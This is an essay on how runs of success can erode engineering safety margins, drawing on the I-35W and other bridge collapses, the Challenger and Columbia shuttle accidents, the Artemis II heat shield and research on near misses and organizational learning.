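On 1 August 2007 a highway bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed during the evening rush hour. Engineers Ireland's *The I-35W highway bridge collapse* reports 13 deaths and 145 injuries. The next day, for *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, Grayson (2007) asked Petroski whether this was the disaster he had forecast. Petroski replied that it should have come around 2000, "but 2007 might still be in the range". He had not studied the bridge, and nobody yet knew why it had collapsed.

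Federal investigators later blamed the Minneapolis bridge's gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that join the beams together. The plates were too thin because of a design error, and the load on them had recently increased. NASA's *Minneapolis Bridge Collapse* explains that engineers had assumed the plates were stronger than the beams. Brady reports that by 2012 Petroski had excluded the collapse from the cycle because undersized plates are not a new type of behaviour.

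He was right to exclude it under Sibly and Walker's rule, but his first answer shows how flexible the forecast was. If a collapse seven years late is still in range, one seven years early presumably is too. The range would then cover 15 of every 30 years, and half of all collapses would fall within it by chance.

Minneapolis is more useful as an example of a good record hiding an error. The bridge stood for forty years on plates that were too thin, while added concrete and heavier traffic reduced whatever margin they had. According to cheme_wordsmithy, a photograph taken in 2003 shows some of the plates already bent, and 575,000 pounds of construction material was on the bridge when it fell. Forty years of service had not shown that the plates could carry that extra load, though this evidence doesn't establish that anyone added the weight because of the bridge's record.

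### Cable-stayed bridges since 2000

Several cable-stayed bridges have fallen since the forecast date, but apparently none because of the vibrations that worried Petroski. In 2007, a temporary support on sandy ground gave way under an approach to an unfinished cable-stayed bridge at Cần Thơ, Vietnam, killing 55 people. In 2009, part of an unfinished bridge fell at Kota, India, killing 48.

The most serious collapse of a completed cable-stayed bridge came in August 2018, when part of the Morandi Bridge in Genoa fell and 43 people died. The bridge, an early example of the type, opened in 1967. Its steel stays were encased in concrete, which made corrosion hard to see. The collapse was a failure of an ageing bridge rather than of a design that engineers had gradually pushed too far.

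The Chirajara Bridge in Colombia is a closer match. In January 2018 one of its towers collapsed during construction, bringing down half of the deck and killing nine workers. Like the Quebec Bridge, it was unfinished and of an established type. But investigators traced the collapse to a design error in the tower, and the main span was under 1,000 feet. Engineers had already completed cable-stayed spans more than three times as long. Neither unusual scale nor wind explains the collapse, which came 18 years after the date Petroski had proposed.

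### A test for 2030

A fatal bridge collapse is almost certain around 2030. ICE's *Poorly maintained bridges are a ticking time bomb* (2025) counts 66 known fatal collapses worldwide since 2000, or about five every two years, with more than 1,200 deaths in total. If collapses occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is over 90%, so a fatal collapse in 2030 would not be evidence of a cycle.

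A useful forecast has to specify in advance which collapses will count. The bridge should be large, of a type that engineers have used successfully for at least twenty years, and should collapse under conditions its designers meant it to withstand. Investigators should also find that greater length or slenderness had made some neglected behaviour critical. A collapse caused by corrosion, a ship collision or an arithmetic mistake would not count, nor would a temporary closure. The four historical gaps between collapses were all within three years of thirty years, so a fair window around 2030 runs from 2027 to 2033.

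If no bridge meets these conditions by the end of 2030, that will count against the cycle. If none does by the end of 2033, the forecast will have failed, as the original forecast for 2000 did. A qualifying collapse would be only modest evidence for the cycle. Sibly and Walker's series has four collapses in the 123 years after the Dee collapse, or about one every 31 years. Even if collapses happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one in any seven-year window.

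## The space shuttle and Starbuck and Milliken's theory of fine-tuning

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. It was the shuttle program's 25th flight, less than five years after the first, and engineers had been arguing since 1977 about the part that failed. The accident came too soon to be explained by the loss of knowledge between generations, which Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker had proposed for bridges. Starbuck and Milliken attributed it to fine-tuning, the gradual trimming of a working system, which does not depend on anyone forgetting.

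### Three theories of what success means

Starbuck and Milliken distinguished three theories about how a success affects the next attempt. The first is that success doesn't change the odds, just as a coin that lands heads is no more likely to land heads again. The second is that success makes the next attempt more dangerous, because people relax and drop precautions. The third is that success makes the next attempt safer, because it shows that the equipment works and gives people practice using it.

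NASA mostly acted on the belief that success brings safety. Feynman found that reviewers often accepted a risk because the shuttle had already flown with it and survived. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The shuttle's record could not settle the disagreement, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

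The belief was still partly reasonable. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, and 13 of them came in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the faults they found, so the engines probably became more reliable.

A safe flight is also some evidence that a rocket is reliable. Suppose you think a rocket's chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 in 25 or 1 in 1,000, which makes your overall estimate about 1 in 49. After 24 successes, 1 in 1,000 looks more plausible, and your estimate should fall to about 1 in 85. But this calculation only works if the 25th flight uses the same rocket in the same conditions. If people conclude from the successes that the rocket is safe and trim its safety margin, the next flight will be riskier than the 24 before it.

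### How fine-tuning works

The process begins when engineers add more protection than they expect to need. They are trained to put safety first, and when they are unsure how strong a part must be, they make it stronger. Managers have to answer for costs, schedules and output, and each success makes the extra strength look more like waste. Both groups are doing their jobs, and an organization that never trimmed any of that strength might build rockets too heavy to fly.

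Each change has a plausible reason, such as making a part lighter so the rocket can carry more cargo. Most changes work, and each success adds to the good record. But organizations usually make several changes at once. If a flight succeeds after three changes, all three look safe, although one may have used up strength that another had added. If the flight goes slightly wrong, nobody can be sure which change was responsible.

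People also get used to the results, a process Starbuck and Milliken called acclimatization. They compare each flight with the previous one instead of with the original design. A 3% cut from the previous flight's margin looks trivial, but 24 such cuts remove more than half of the original margin.

In Starbuck and Milliken's account, only a serious failure stops fine-tuning, because people can explain away minor trouble, or repair it and carry on.

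### The booster joint

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments. The joint's design came from the Titan IIIC rocket, which had flown more than a thousand such joints successfully. Graves (2020), in *Creating a World Class Safety Culture*, compares the two designs. The shuttle's had a second O-ring and a port for leak testing, but it used putty instead of Titan's tightly fitting insulation to keep hot gas away from the rings, and it left out Titan's heater strip.

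At ignition, pressure made the booster's casing bulge and the joint open slightly, so the O-rings had to move quickly to keep it sealed. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint could open far enough for the rings to lose contact with the metal. Thiokol did not believe the result. NASA recommended a redesign but in 1980 certified the joint with larger rings and thicker shims, partly because of Titan's record and seven test firings. Before those firings, workers had climbed inside the motors and filled any holes in the putty, so the hot gas that later damaged the rings never reached them in the tests.

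NASA then put more strain on the joint. In 1983 it introduced lighter casings, whose thinner walls bulged more, and a motor with higher thrust, which raised the pressure inside. Both changes let the shuttle carry heavier cargo. Around the same time, engineers raised the air pressure in the leak test to make sure the rings, not the putty, were holding it. The extra pressure could blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Inspectors found heat damage in these joints after one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen. Because the changes came so close together, it was hard to tell how much each had contributed to the damage.

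The table, based on Graves's history, lists the damage and the main reason for continuing to fly.

| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage | Reason for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | First O-ring eroded by 0.053 inch | A ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in a test |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Less than in 1981 |
| April 1984 | 63°F | Heat marks | Less than in 1981 |
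| August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion of 0.026 inch | Less than in 1981 |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Gas passed the first ring in two joints and heated the second | Erosion within past experience, and the second ring was a backup |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Gas passed the first ring in two joints | Similar to earlier flights |
| 12 January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Similar to earlier flights |
| 28 January 1986 | 28°F or lower | The joint failed | – |

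Each time the damage got worse, the new result became the standard for judging later flights. The second O-ring made this easier, although NASA had formally stopped counting it as a reliable backup in December 1982 because the joint might open too far for it to seal. The case for the April 1985 flight still listed it as redundant and described the damage as "not desirable, but is acceptable".

Feynman objected that nobody had designed the rings to erode. The erosion was a warning that the joint was not working as intended, so its depth was not a measure of safety. Officials who claimed a safety factor of three made the mistake he illustrated with the cracked bridge beam. They also relied on a formula fitted to data that scattered by up to a factor of two around the curve. Twice the worst erosion in the table is 0.106 inch, deeper than the damage the test had covered.

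Tests after the accident showed that the putty could hold back the hot gas until after the joint had begun to open, a failure mode nobody had considered. In one test at 20°F the delay was 1.9 seconds. Below 30°F the second ring consistently failed to seal after such a delay. Graves thinks this probably happened on Challenger. If he is right, engineers had spent four years measuring the margin against erosion while missing a different failure mode that had almost no margin in the cold.

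### A step model of trimming and repair

A simple model, which is not in Starbuck and Milliken's paper, shows how often such a process would lead to failure. Suppose an organization reduces its margin by one step after each success and raises it by *k* steps after each failure. Let *p* be the probability of failure on the next attempt, which rises as the margin shrinks. The average change in the margin is:

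*pk* − (1 − *p*)

When this is negative, the margin shrinks and failure becomes more likely, and the opposite happens when it is positive. It is zero when *pk* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/(*k* + 1).

If *k* is 24, the failure probability settles around 1 in 25, because 24 successes remove as many steps as one failure restores. If *k* is 99, it settles around 1 in 100.

The starting margin does not appear in the formula, so an organization that starts 200 steps above the balance point may have about 200 nearly trouble-free attempts but ends up with the same failure rate. Stronger materials don't help in the long run either, because the organization keeps trimming the margin until the old rate returns.

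The result changes a great deal if people respond to near misses. Suppose there are nine near misses for every failure, and the organization adds 24 steps after either. Near misses and failures together then settle at 1 in 25 attempts, and failures alone at 1 in 250. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people treat near misses as warnings.

The shuttle lost two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, but two losses are too few to estimate *k*. The model also assumes a single margin, but a shuttle has many, and after a failure, engineers may restore only the one that ran out.

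### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) explained the same decisions differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She attributed them to the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal a signal it once treated as a fault. Writers on AI agents have since borrowed the term.

Fine-tuning changes the system, for example by introducing a thinner casing. Normalization changes how people interpret what the system does, as when they decide that eroded O-rings are acceptable. Either can happen without the other. A company can trim a machine that has never shown a fault, or keep using an unchanged machine after people stop worrying about its faults. The two probably reinforced each other in the boosters. Lighter casings put more strain on the joint, and accepting the damage allowed NASA to keep using the lighter casings.

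The theories also differ about the people involved. Starbuck and Milliken describe engineers and managers as wanting partly different things, whereas Vaughan found that they mostly shared a sincere belief that the risk was acceptable. Feynman had compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot gives little reassurance about the next. Vaughan replied that nobody at NASA thought they were playing it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she described "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in which engineering analysis and later successes convinced people that it was safe to fly.

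*O-rings and production pressure* (2019) summarizes the memoir of Allan McDonald, who had directed Thiokol's booster project and blamed commercial pressure for the decision to launch. On the evening before the launch, with temperatures in the twenties forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the O-rings below 53°F. NASA officials reacted angrily, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. NASA was also trying to reach 24 launches a year.

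Pressure explains well what happened that evening, when the managers reversed a recommendation and no engineer spoke in favour of launching. It explains less well why engineers had supported flying with damaged joints since 1981, and Vaughan's account fits those years better. Even the 53°F limit came mainly from past success, because that was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, and its joints had held. One NASA official answered that the boosters were qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. The forecast was below both Thiokol's limit and NASA's range, so neither supported a launch.

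### The objection from hindsight

A theory that fine-tuning continues until something breaks is hard to refute, because any failure can be read as fine-tuning that went too far and any working system as fine-tuning that has not finished. Starbuck and Milliken also started from a disaster and looked back for causes, as Petroski did.

Documents written before the accident partly answer this objection, since the reasons in the table come from arguments that engineers made for the next flight without knowing how it would turn out. The main engines provide another check, because they worked properly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman examined them to see whether NASA had lowered its standards elsewhere too.

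Richard Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for certifying the shuttle's engines. Originally, NASA could certify an engine for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failure. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The original rule would have set the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. It also began to count only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Past success was one of the things that reassured NASA, but it also needed a high limit because one of Challenger's engines was due to run for nearly that long.

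The shuttle's flight software is a counterexample. Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards among the people who checked it. As Starbuck and Milliken would predict, managers had suggested cutting the expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the programme, but the tests continued. Success may therefore create pressure to cut safeguards without making the cuts inevitable.

The claim that only a serious failure stops the process is too strong even for the joint. In mid-1984 Thiokol began a 27-month programme to fix the erosion, and in July 1985 it ordered steel for casings that would open less at the joints. According to Graves, the improved design would have been ready by mid-1986. The warnings led to a redesign, but shuttle flights continued in the meantime.

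It is less clear whether people could have recognized the danger of cold. Graves, who became the boosters' chief engineer in 1995, thinks the engineers' worries on the last evening were not technically well founded. They had nine cases of damage, and the warm ones looked much like the cold ones. But those cases left out the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches from which NASA recovered the boosters. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest launches were all among the seven with damage.

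In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used only data from before the accident and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. They knew which question to ask because Challenger had already failed, but no one would have needed hindsight to ask for a chart of all the flights before the launch.

### Columbia's foam

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and the shuttle flew 87 successful missions. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry.

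NASA had designed the tank not to shed foam, but pieces had been hitting shuttles since the early flights. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank that later damaged Columbia. Graves attended the review before the next flight. The official responsible for the tank mentioned three earlier losses from that area, although there had been five, and said the last had happened more than ten years before. NASA's safety director started asking questions but stopped after hearing that foam loss was already an accepted risk. Graves voted to fly, then told a colleague in the hallway that he would have voted no if he had been on the board.

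While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team wrote in an email that the case for flying after the October incident had been "lousy". The foam that hit Columbia weighed 1.7 pounds and struck at about 550 miles per hour. Some people at NASA compared the impact to a car hitting a polystyrene cooler, but energy rises with the square of speed, so the impact had a hundred times the energy it would have had at 55 miles per hour.

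Columbia is a better example of normalization than of fine-tuning. NASA had changed the foam's design and materials over the years, but there is little sign that it knowingly reduced the safety margin for foam strikes. People saw shuttles return safely with minor damage and came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In response to the 1986 disaster, NASA had strengthened the joint but had not become equally suspicious of other parts that were not working as designed.

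Graves later proposed seven points that every case for flying should address. They include whether engineers understand the physics, what the worst outcome would be, and whether the conclusion rests on data or on expert opinion. The 2002 case for flying listed the worst outcome as the loss of the shuttle and crew but included no physical explanation or engineering data.

### The Artemis II heat shield

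NASA faced a similar decision about Orion, the capsule it uses to take astronauts around the Moon. Orion's heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, chunks of char broke off instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that this happened in more than 100 places and listed it among several problems that posed "significant risks" to a crew.

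According to NASA, gas had built up inside the Avcoat because the material was not porous enough. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and re-entered. Heating eased between the dips, so porous char formed more slowly while gas kept building up, until the pressure cracked the material. Ground tests had missed the problem because they used much higher heating rates, which produced porous char quickly. The tests looked stricter than the flight but did not reproduce the conditions that caused the damage.

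NASA ran 121 further tests and reproduced the cracking. It also found that the few naturally porous areas of the Artemis I shield had not cracked, which supported its explanation. An independent review team agreed on the cause. NASA decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the shield it had already built, but to change the re-entry path so that less gas would build up. It also said that a crew on Artemis I would have been safe.

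The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he called the Artemis I shield a failure. He went to a January 2026 meeting at NASA headquarters expecting a technical debate, but the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened it by announcing that the decision was final. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) describes the same meeting as a half-day review with outside experts, after which Isaacman expressed "full confidence".

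Camarda thought NASA was repeating the errors that preceded Challenger and Columbia. According to *Fears the Artemis II heat shield may not be safe* (2026), the writer Maciej Cegłowski summarized Camarda's argument on the eve of the launch: NASA had responded to an unexpected failure with simplified models that looked quantitative but had little basis in physics, much like the formula for O-ring erosion. Camarda said in a CNN report republished by AccuWeather that NASA could have solved the problem much earlier. Schedule was a consideration, since Scientific American quotes one view that fitting a different shield would have caused even more delay.

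Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports nine spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The safe return alone is weak evidence of who was right, but the inspection is much stronger evidence. NASA had identified a cause, changed the conditions that produced it and found far less damage, as its explanation implied. This is more like measuring how far a beam sags than noticing that it did not break, and it weakens the charge that NASA did not understand the physics. But it does not show how much margin the shield had left, or whether the same shield would be safe on a longer, skipping re-entry.

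NASA handled Orion differently from the O-rings. It waited more than three years before putting a crew on the next flight, reproduced the fault and reduced the strain on the heat shield. The critics still had a point about normalization, because NASA was flying people on a shield it knew did not work as designed.

So far, the good result has not led NASA to keep the old design. For Artemis III, the agency has changed how it makes the Avcoat so that the blocks are more uniform and consistently porous. Engineers are still testing samples from the Artemis II shield.

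## Experiments and accident records on how success changes risk-taking

Petroski, like Starbuck and Milliken, worked backwards from disasters. Psychologists and management researchers have instead run experiments and studied records that include successes. Their results are relevant to Starbuck and Milliken's three theories, in which a success leaves the chance that the next attempt succeeds unchanged, lowers it or raises it.

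### Lucky escapes in the laboratory

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University study near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and clearly differently only after a failure.

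A second set of experiments tested what people would do themselves. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In one version, described in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, students earned payoffs for managing a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often and felt less at risk.

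A safe outcome is some evidence that a danger is smaller than it looked, which could justify their feeling safer, but one such outcome should change a well-founded estimate very little. If 10 of 100 earlier attempts failed, one more safe attempt lowers the estimated chance of failure from 10% to 9.9%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people felt safer because they had lowered their estimate of the probability, and concluded that people's sense of danger fell even though they did not necessarily lower that estimate.

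Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same pattern with natural disasters. People who knew of a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance and less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Specialists in risk and natural disasters also bought less insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, some participants bought none.

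These experiments isolate the effect of a lucky escape better than any historical case can. But they compare people who heard about an escape with people who heard nothing, so they don't show whether a long run of ordinary successes has the same effect. Their participants also stood to lose far less than an engineer who approves a bridge.

### Near misses that work as warnings

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. In an article on PreventionWeb, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which seem to show that a system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which seem to show that it nearly failed. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just above your house, you could conclude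 that the house is safe or that you should move.

Studies outside the laboratory are similarly divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier research in which some farmers became more cautious after a close call and others became less so. Dolan (2019) cites research suggesting that pilots may learn the wrong lessons from close calls because they judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only a third correctly recognized a near miss. Most of the others classed it as a hazard or a harmful event, so they were hardly treating it as a success. Even so, about half of the nurses said they rarely or never reported near misses.

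*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four further studies and is the closest thing to an outside replication of the laboratory work. Participants led to think in concrete terms rated the manager of a near miss more favourably than those led to think abstractly did. Kirshner's explanation is that concrete thinking draws attention to the particular case and away from how often such cases go wrong. The wider theory behind this explanation has since done badly in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, in which many laboratories ran four tests of it. One test found an effect of 0.006 standard deviations, which is practically zero. But the tests concerned a different part of the theory, so they weaken Kirshner's explanation more than the finding.

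Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If so, other industries may overlook even more of the near misses that look harmless.

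Near-miss data are also hard to interpret. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports how often, over one month, aircraft on the ground at four airports came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
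| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

The university's article puts Atlanta's rate 31% above that of Minneapolis, but the counts it prints make Atlanta's rate slightly lower. Madsen and his colleagues ask whether frequent close encounters mean that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together. They could not tell from the collision record, because no aircraft collided at any of the four airports.

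### What rocket launches teach

Space launches are useful for comparing the effects of success and failure because both outcomes are common and easy to tell apart. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined whether launch organizations improve because of their successes, their failures or both. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about 9%, failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

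Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. After a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, and 4% of the knowledge from a success. The estimate for successes is probably less reliable, because University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports little significant learning from success, and it is hard to measure how fast a very small effect disappears.

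An organization that learns nothing from a success has not necessarily become more dangerous. On its own, the lack of learning in the launch study therefore fits the theory that success leaves the odds of failure unchanged better than the theory that success raises them. The study is nonetheless often cited, including in strategy+business, as evidence that success breeds complacency.

### Finding lessons in random numbers

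A more serious problem with the launch study is that its method can indicate learning where there is none, as *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows. The method, commonly used in this field, predicts the next outcome from separate running totals of earlier successes and failures.

If a rocket fails purely at random and we group its launches by how many failures came before each one, each complete group is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure therefore comes when the total of earlier successes is highest for that group. As a result, earlier successes appear in the regression to make failure more likely. Because the rocket's real failure rate never changes, this effect must be offset by another in which earlier failures appear to make the rocket safer.

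The paper's example used 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. In one sample, the regression implied that each earlier failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, and that every 100 earlier successes raised it by 1.4 points. Both results were statistically significant but false, since the chance of failure was always 1%. When the researchers repeated the exercise 1,000 times, they usually got false results like these.

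The researchers then tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a death within about a day of surgery as a failure. The regression showed strong learning from failure in the real records, but the effect was twice as large when the researchers assigned the deaths at random. A better method is to check only whether the previous patient's death changes the next patient's chances. Across more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk was 0.74 percentage points higher after a death, from a base of about 1%. That is no sign of learning, although temporary problems at a hospital could cause two deaths in a row.

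*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among those that used running totals, but it did not reanalyse the launches. Madsen and Desai's extra controls may have reduced the problem. Until someone repeats their analysis with a sounder method, the launch study is weak evidence that failures teach more than successes. It is even weaker evidence that success is harmful, because the flaw itself makes success look harmful.

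Interviews also give reason to doubt that organizations routinely learn from failure. The same paper quotes management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organizations deserved blame. They usually said between 2% and 5%, but admitted treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy. People who expect blame hide their failures, so others can't learn from them.

### Sticking with what worked

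In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied whether success makes companies slow to change. The US government deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, which exposed both industries to much tougher competition. The researchers compared the five years before deregulation with the five years after for 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies. They measured success by profit as a share of sales, relative to the industry median. They measured persistence by how little seven indicators of strategy, such as average load or marketing cost per mile, varied after deregulation.

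Companies that had been more successful changed less. An airline one standard deviation more profitable than average before 1978 scored 0.83 standard deviations higher on persistence afterwards. The figure for trucking was 0.24. Persistent companies' performance also declined more after deregulation, but this effect was strong only among airlines and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in trucking.

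Part of that decline may be regression to the mean. A company that has had five unusually good years will probably do less well in the next five, whatever strategy it follows. The most persistent companies tended to have the best past results, and the researchers did not control for those results when they analysed the decline.

Their laboratory study avoids some of these problems. Each of 168 students ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, and the researchers made some of them more successful by giving them better advice at the start. After the eighth round, the simulated government opened the market to more competition and growth began to slow. Rapidly expanding the sales force and advertising had worked until then, but no longer did. Students in the more successful groups persisted with this strategy more than the others.

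Success made the students slightly less likely to buy information from executives who had questioned their judgement, though it did not reduce how much information they bought overall. Students who consulted those critics less were more likely to keep the old strategy. This is a small experimental parallel to Quebec, where Robert Douglas's objections were overruled.

The persistent students also lost more profit, but the researchers had programmed the game to punish the old strategy. A bigger weakness is that the researchers created success by giving students detailed advice about the old strategy. The successful students may have kept using it because someone had recommended it rather than because it had worked.

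Persistence also differs from fine-tuning, because these companies carried on as before. It is more like using a design rule outside the range where it is valid. Audia and colleagues measured profit, so their results provide no direct evidence about safety.

The conference paper *Missed It By ‘That Much’ (2026)* proposes narrowly missing a target as a different trigger for corporate risk-taking. It argues that managers then take excessive risks because they are frustrated and keep imagining how they could have reached the target. This near miss is a failure that was almost a success, the reverse of Dillon and Tinsley's. If this is right, some of the risk-taking that follows a good period may begin when results first fall slightly short.

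### Caution after a serious drug error

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) asked why organizations that have learned to be careful become careless again. They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on all the companies that introduced newly approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. There were 146 such companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*

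After a serious error with one of its drugs, a company ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results. It also paid less attention to other goals, such as innovation. Over time the error had less effect on its safety efforts, the company turned its attention back to the other goals, and further errors followed.

The study includes companies that had no serious error during the period, so it avoids the worst problem of collapse histories. It also follows the sequence from caution to relaxation to new errors, which no experiment does. But the extra caution could fade for many reasons. Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, told Becker's that success in preventing another failure creates a false sense of security. He also said the media lose interest and new products or cost cuts come to seem more urgent. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety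 mistakes?* adds staff turnover and reorganization.

Only the false sense of security is erosion caused by success. Turnover is closer to Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's account of lost knowledge, though it takes years rather than a generation. Some of the decline may have been sensible, because a company that has found and fixed a fault no longer needs extra trials to look for it.

### The step nobody has measured

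For success to cause a disaster by eroding a safety margin, people must first see a good record and feel safer, then choose to reduce the margin, and the smaller margin must lead to a failure. Each study tests a different part of this sequence.

| Study | Evidence | Link tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon and Tinsley, and the hurricane experiments | Students, NASA staff, the public and risk specialists | From a lucky escape to belief and choice |
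| Audia and colleagues | 150 companies and 168 students | From success to belief and choice, then to profit |
| Madsen and colleagues | US airlines, 1990–2007 | From accidents and near misses to later safety |
| Madsen and Desai | More than 4,600 launches | From success and failure to later failure rate |
| Haunschild and colleagues | 146 drug companies | From a serious error to safety effort, then to later errors |

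None of these studies measures a safety margin. The drug study comes closest, but the size of a clinical trial measures effort, and a company could run smaller trials without its drugs becoming less safe. The airline and launch studies compare past events with later outcomes, so they cannot show whether anyone reduced a safety margin in between.

A direct test would follow many organizations from their first attempt. For each launch, say, researchers would record the fuel reserve, the hours of testing and the checks managers waived, along with the reasons given at the time. They could then see whether margins shrank faster after successes than after delays or budget cuts, and whether the organizations that cut their margins most failed most often.

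### How practice can hide a thinner margin

Madsen and Desai began from the common finding that organizations perform better as they gain experience. University of Colorado Denver also cites research in which older airlines had fewer accidents, though this could be because unsafe airlines went out of business. Research on heart surgeons gives more direct evidence. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that Staats and Gino (2013) found surgeons did better after more of their own successes and worse after more of their own failures. Staats and Gino also used running totals, but the flaw in that method pushes results the other way, so it is unlikely to explain their finding.

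There is good reason to expect practice to help. Audia and colleagues point out that sticking with one method builds skill and makes it easier to see which actions cause which results, as long as conditions stay the same. In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) returned to launch vehicles to study how the timing of repeated activities affects this kind of learning.

Practice can reduce the number of mistakes while a shrinking margin makes each mistake more dangerous. Suppose a crew makes a mistake on 10% of its attempts, and the margin is large enough that only 1% of mistakes cause an accident. With practice, the crew makes mistakes on 2% of attempts. Its managers notice and trim the margin, so 4% of mistakes now cause an accident.

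| Situation | Attempts with a mistake | Mistakes that cause an accident | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| After practice and trimming | 2% | 4% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Same margin, unfamiliar conditions | 10% | 4% | 1 in 250 |

The accident rate falls slightly, although the margin now gives much less protection. Anyone looking at the record would conclude that trimming the margin was safe. If the crew then moves to unfamiliar conditions and makes as many mistakes as it did when it had no experience, accidents become four times as common as they were then.

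An accident in March 2000 shows how a practised technique can use up a safety margin. Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that pilots call a "slam dunk". Georgetown University reports that the technique had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. This time the aircraft ran off the end, broke through a 14-foot metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that the same landing would probably have ended safely on a longer runway.

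## Waymo's driverless cars

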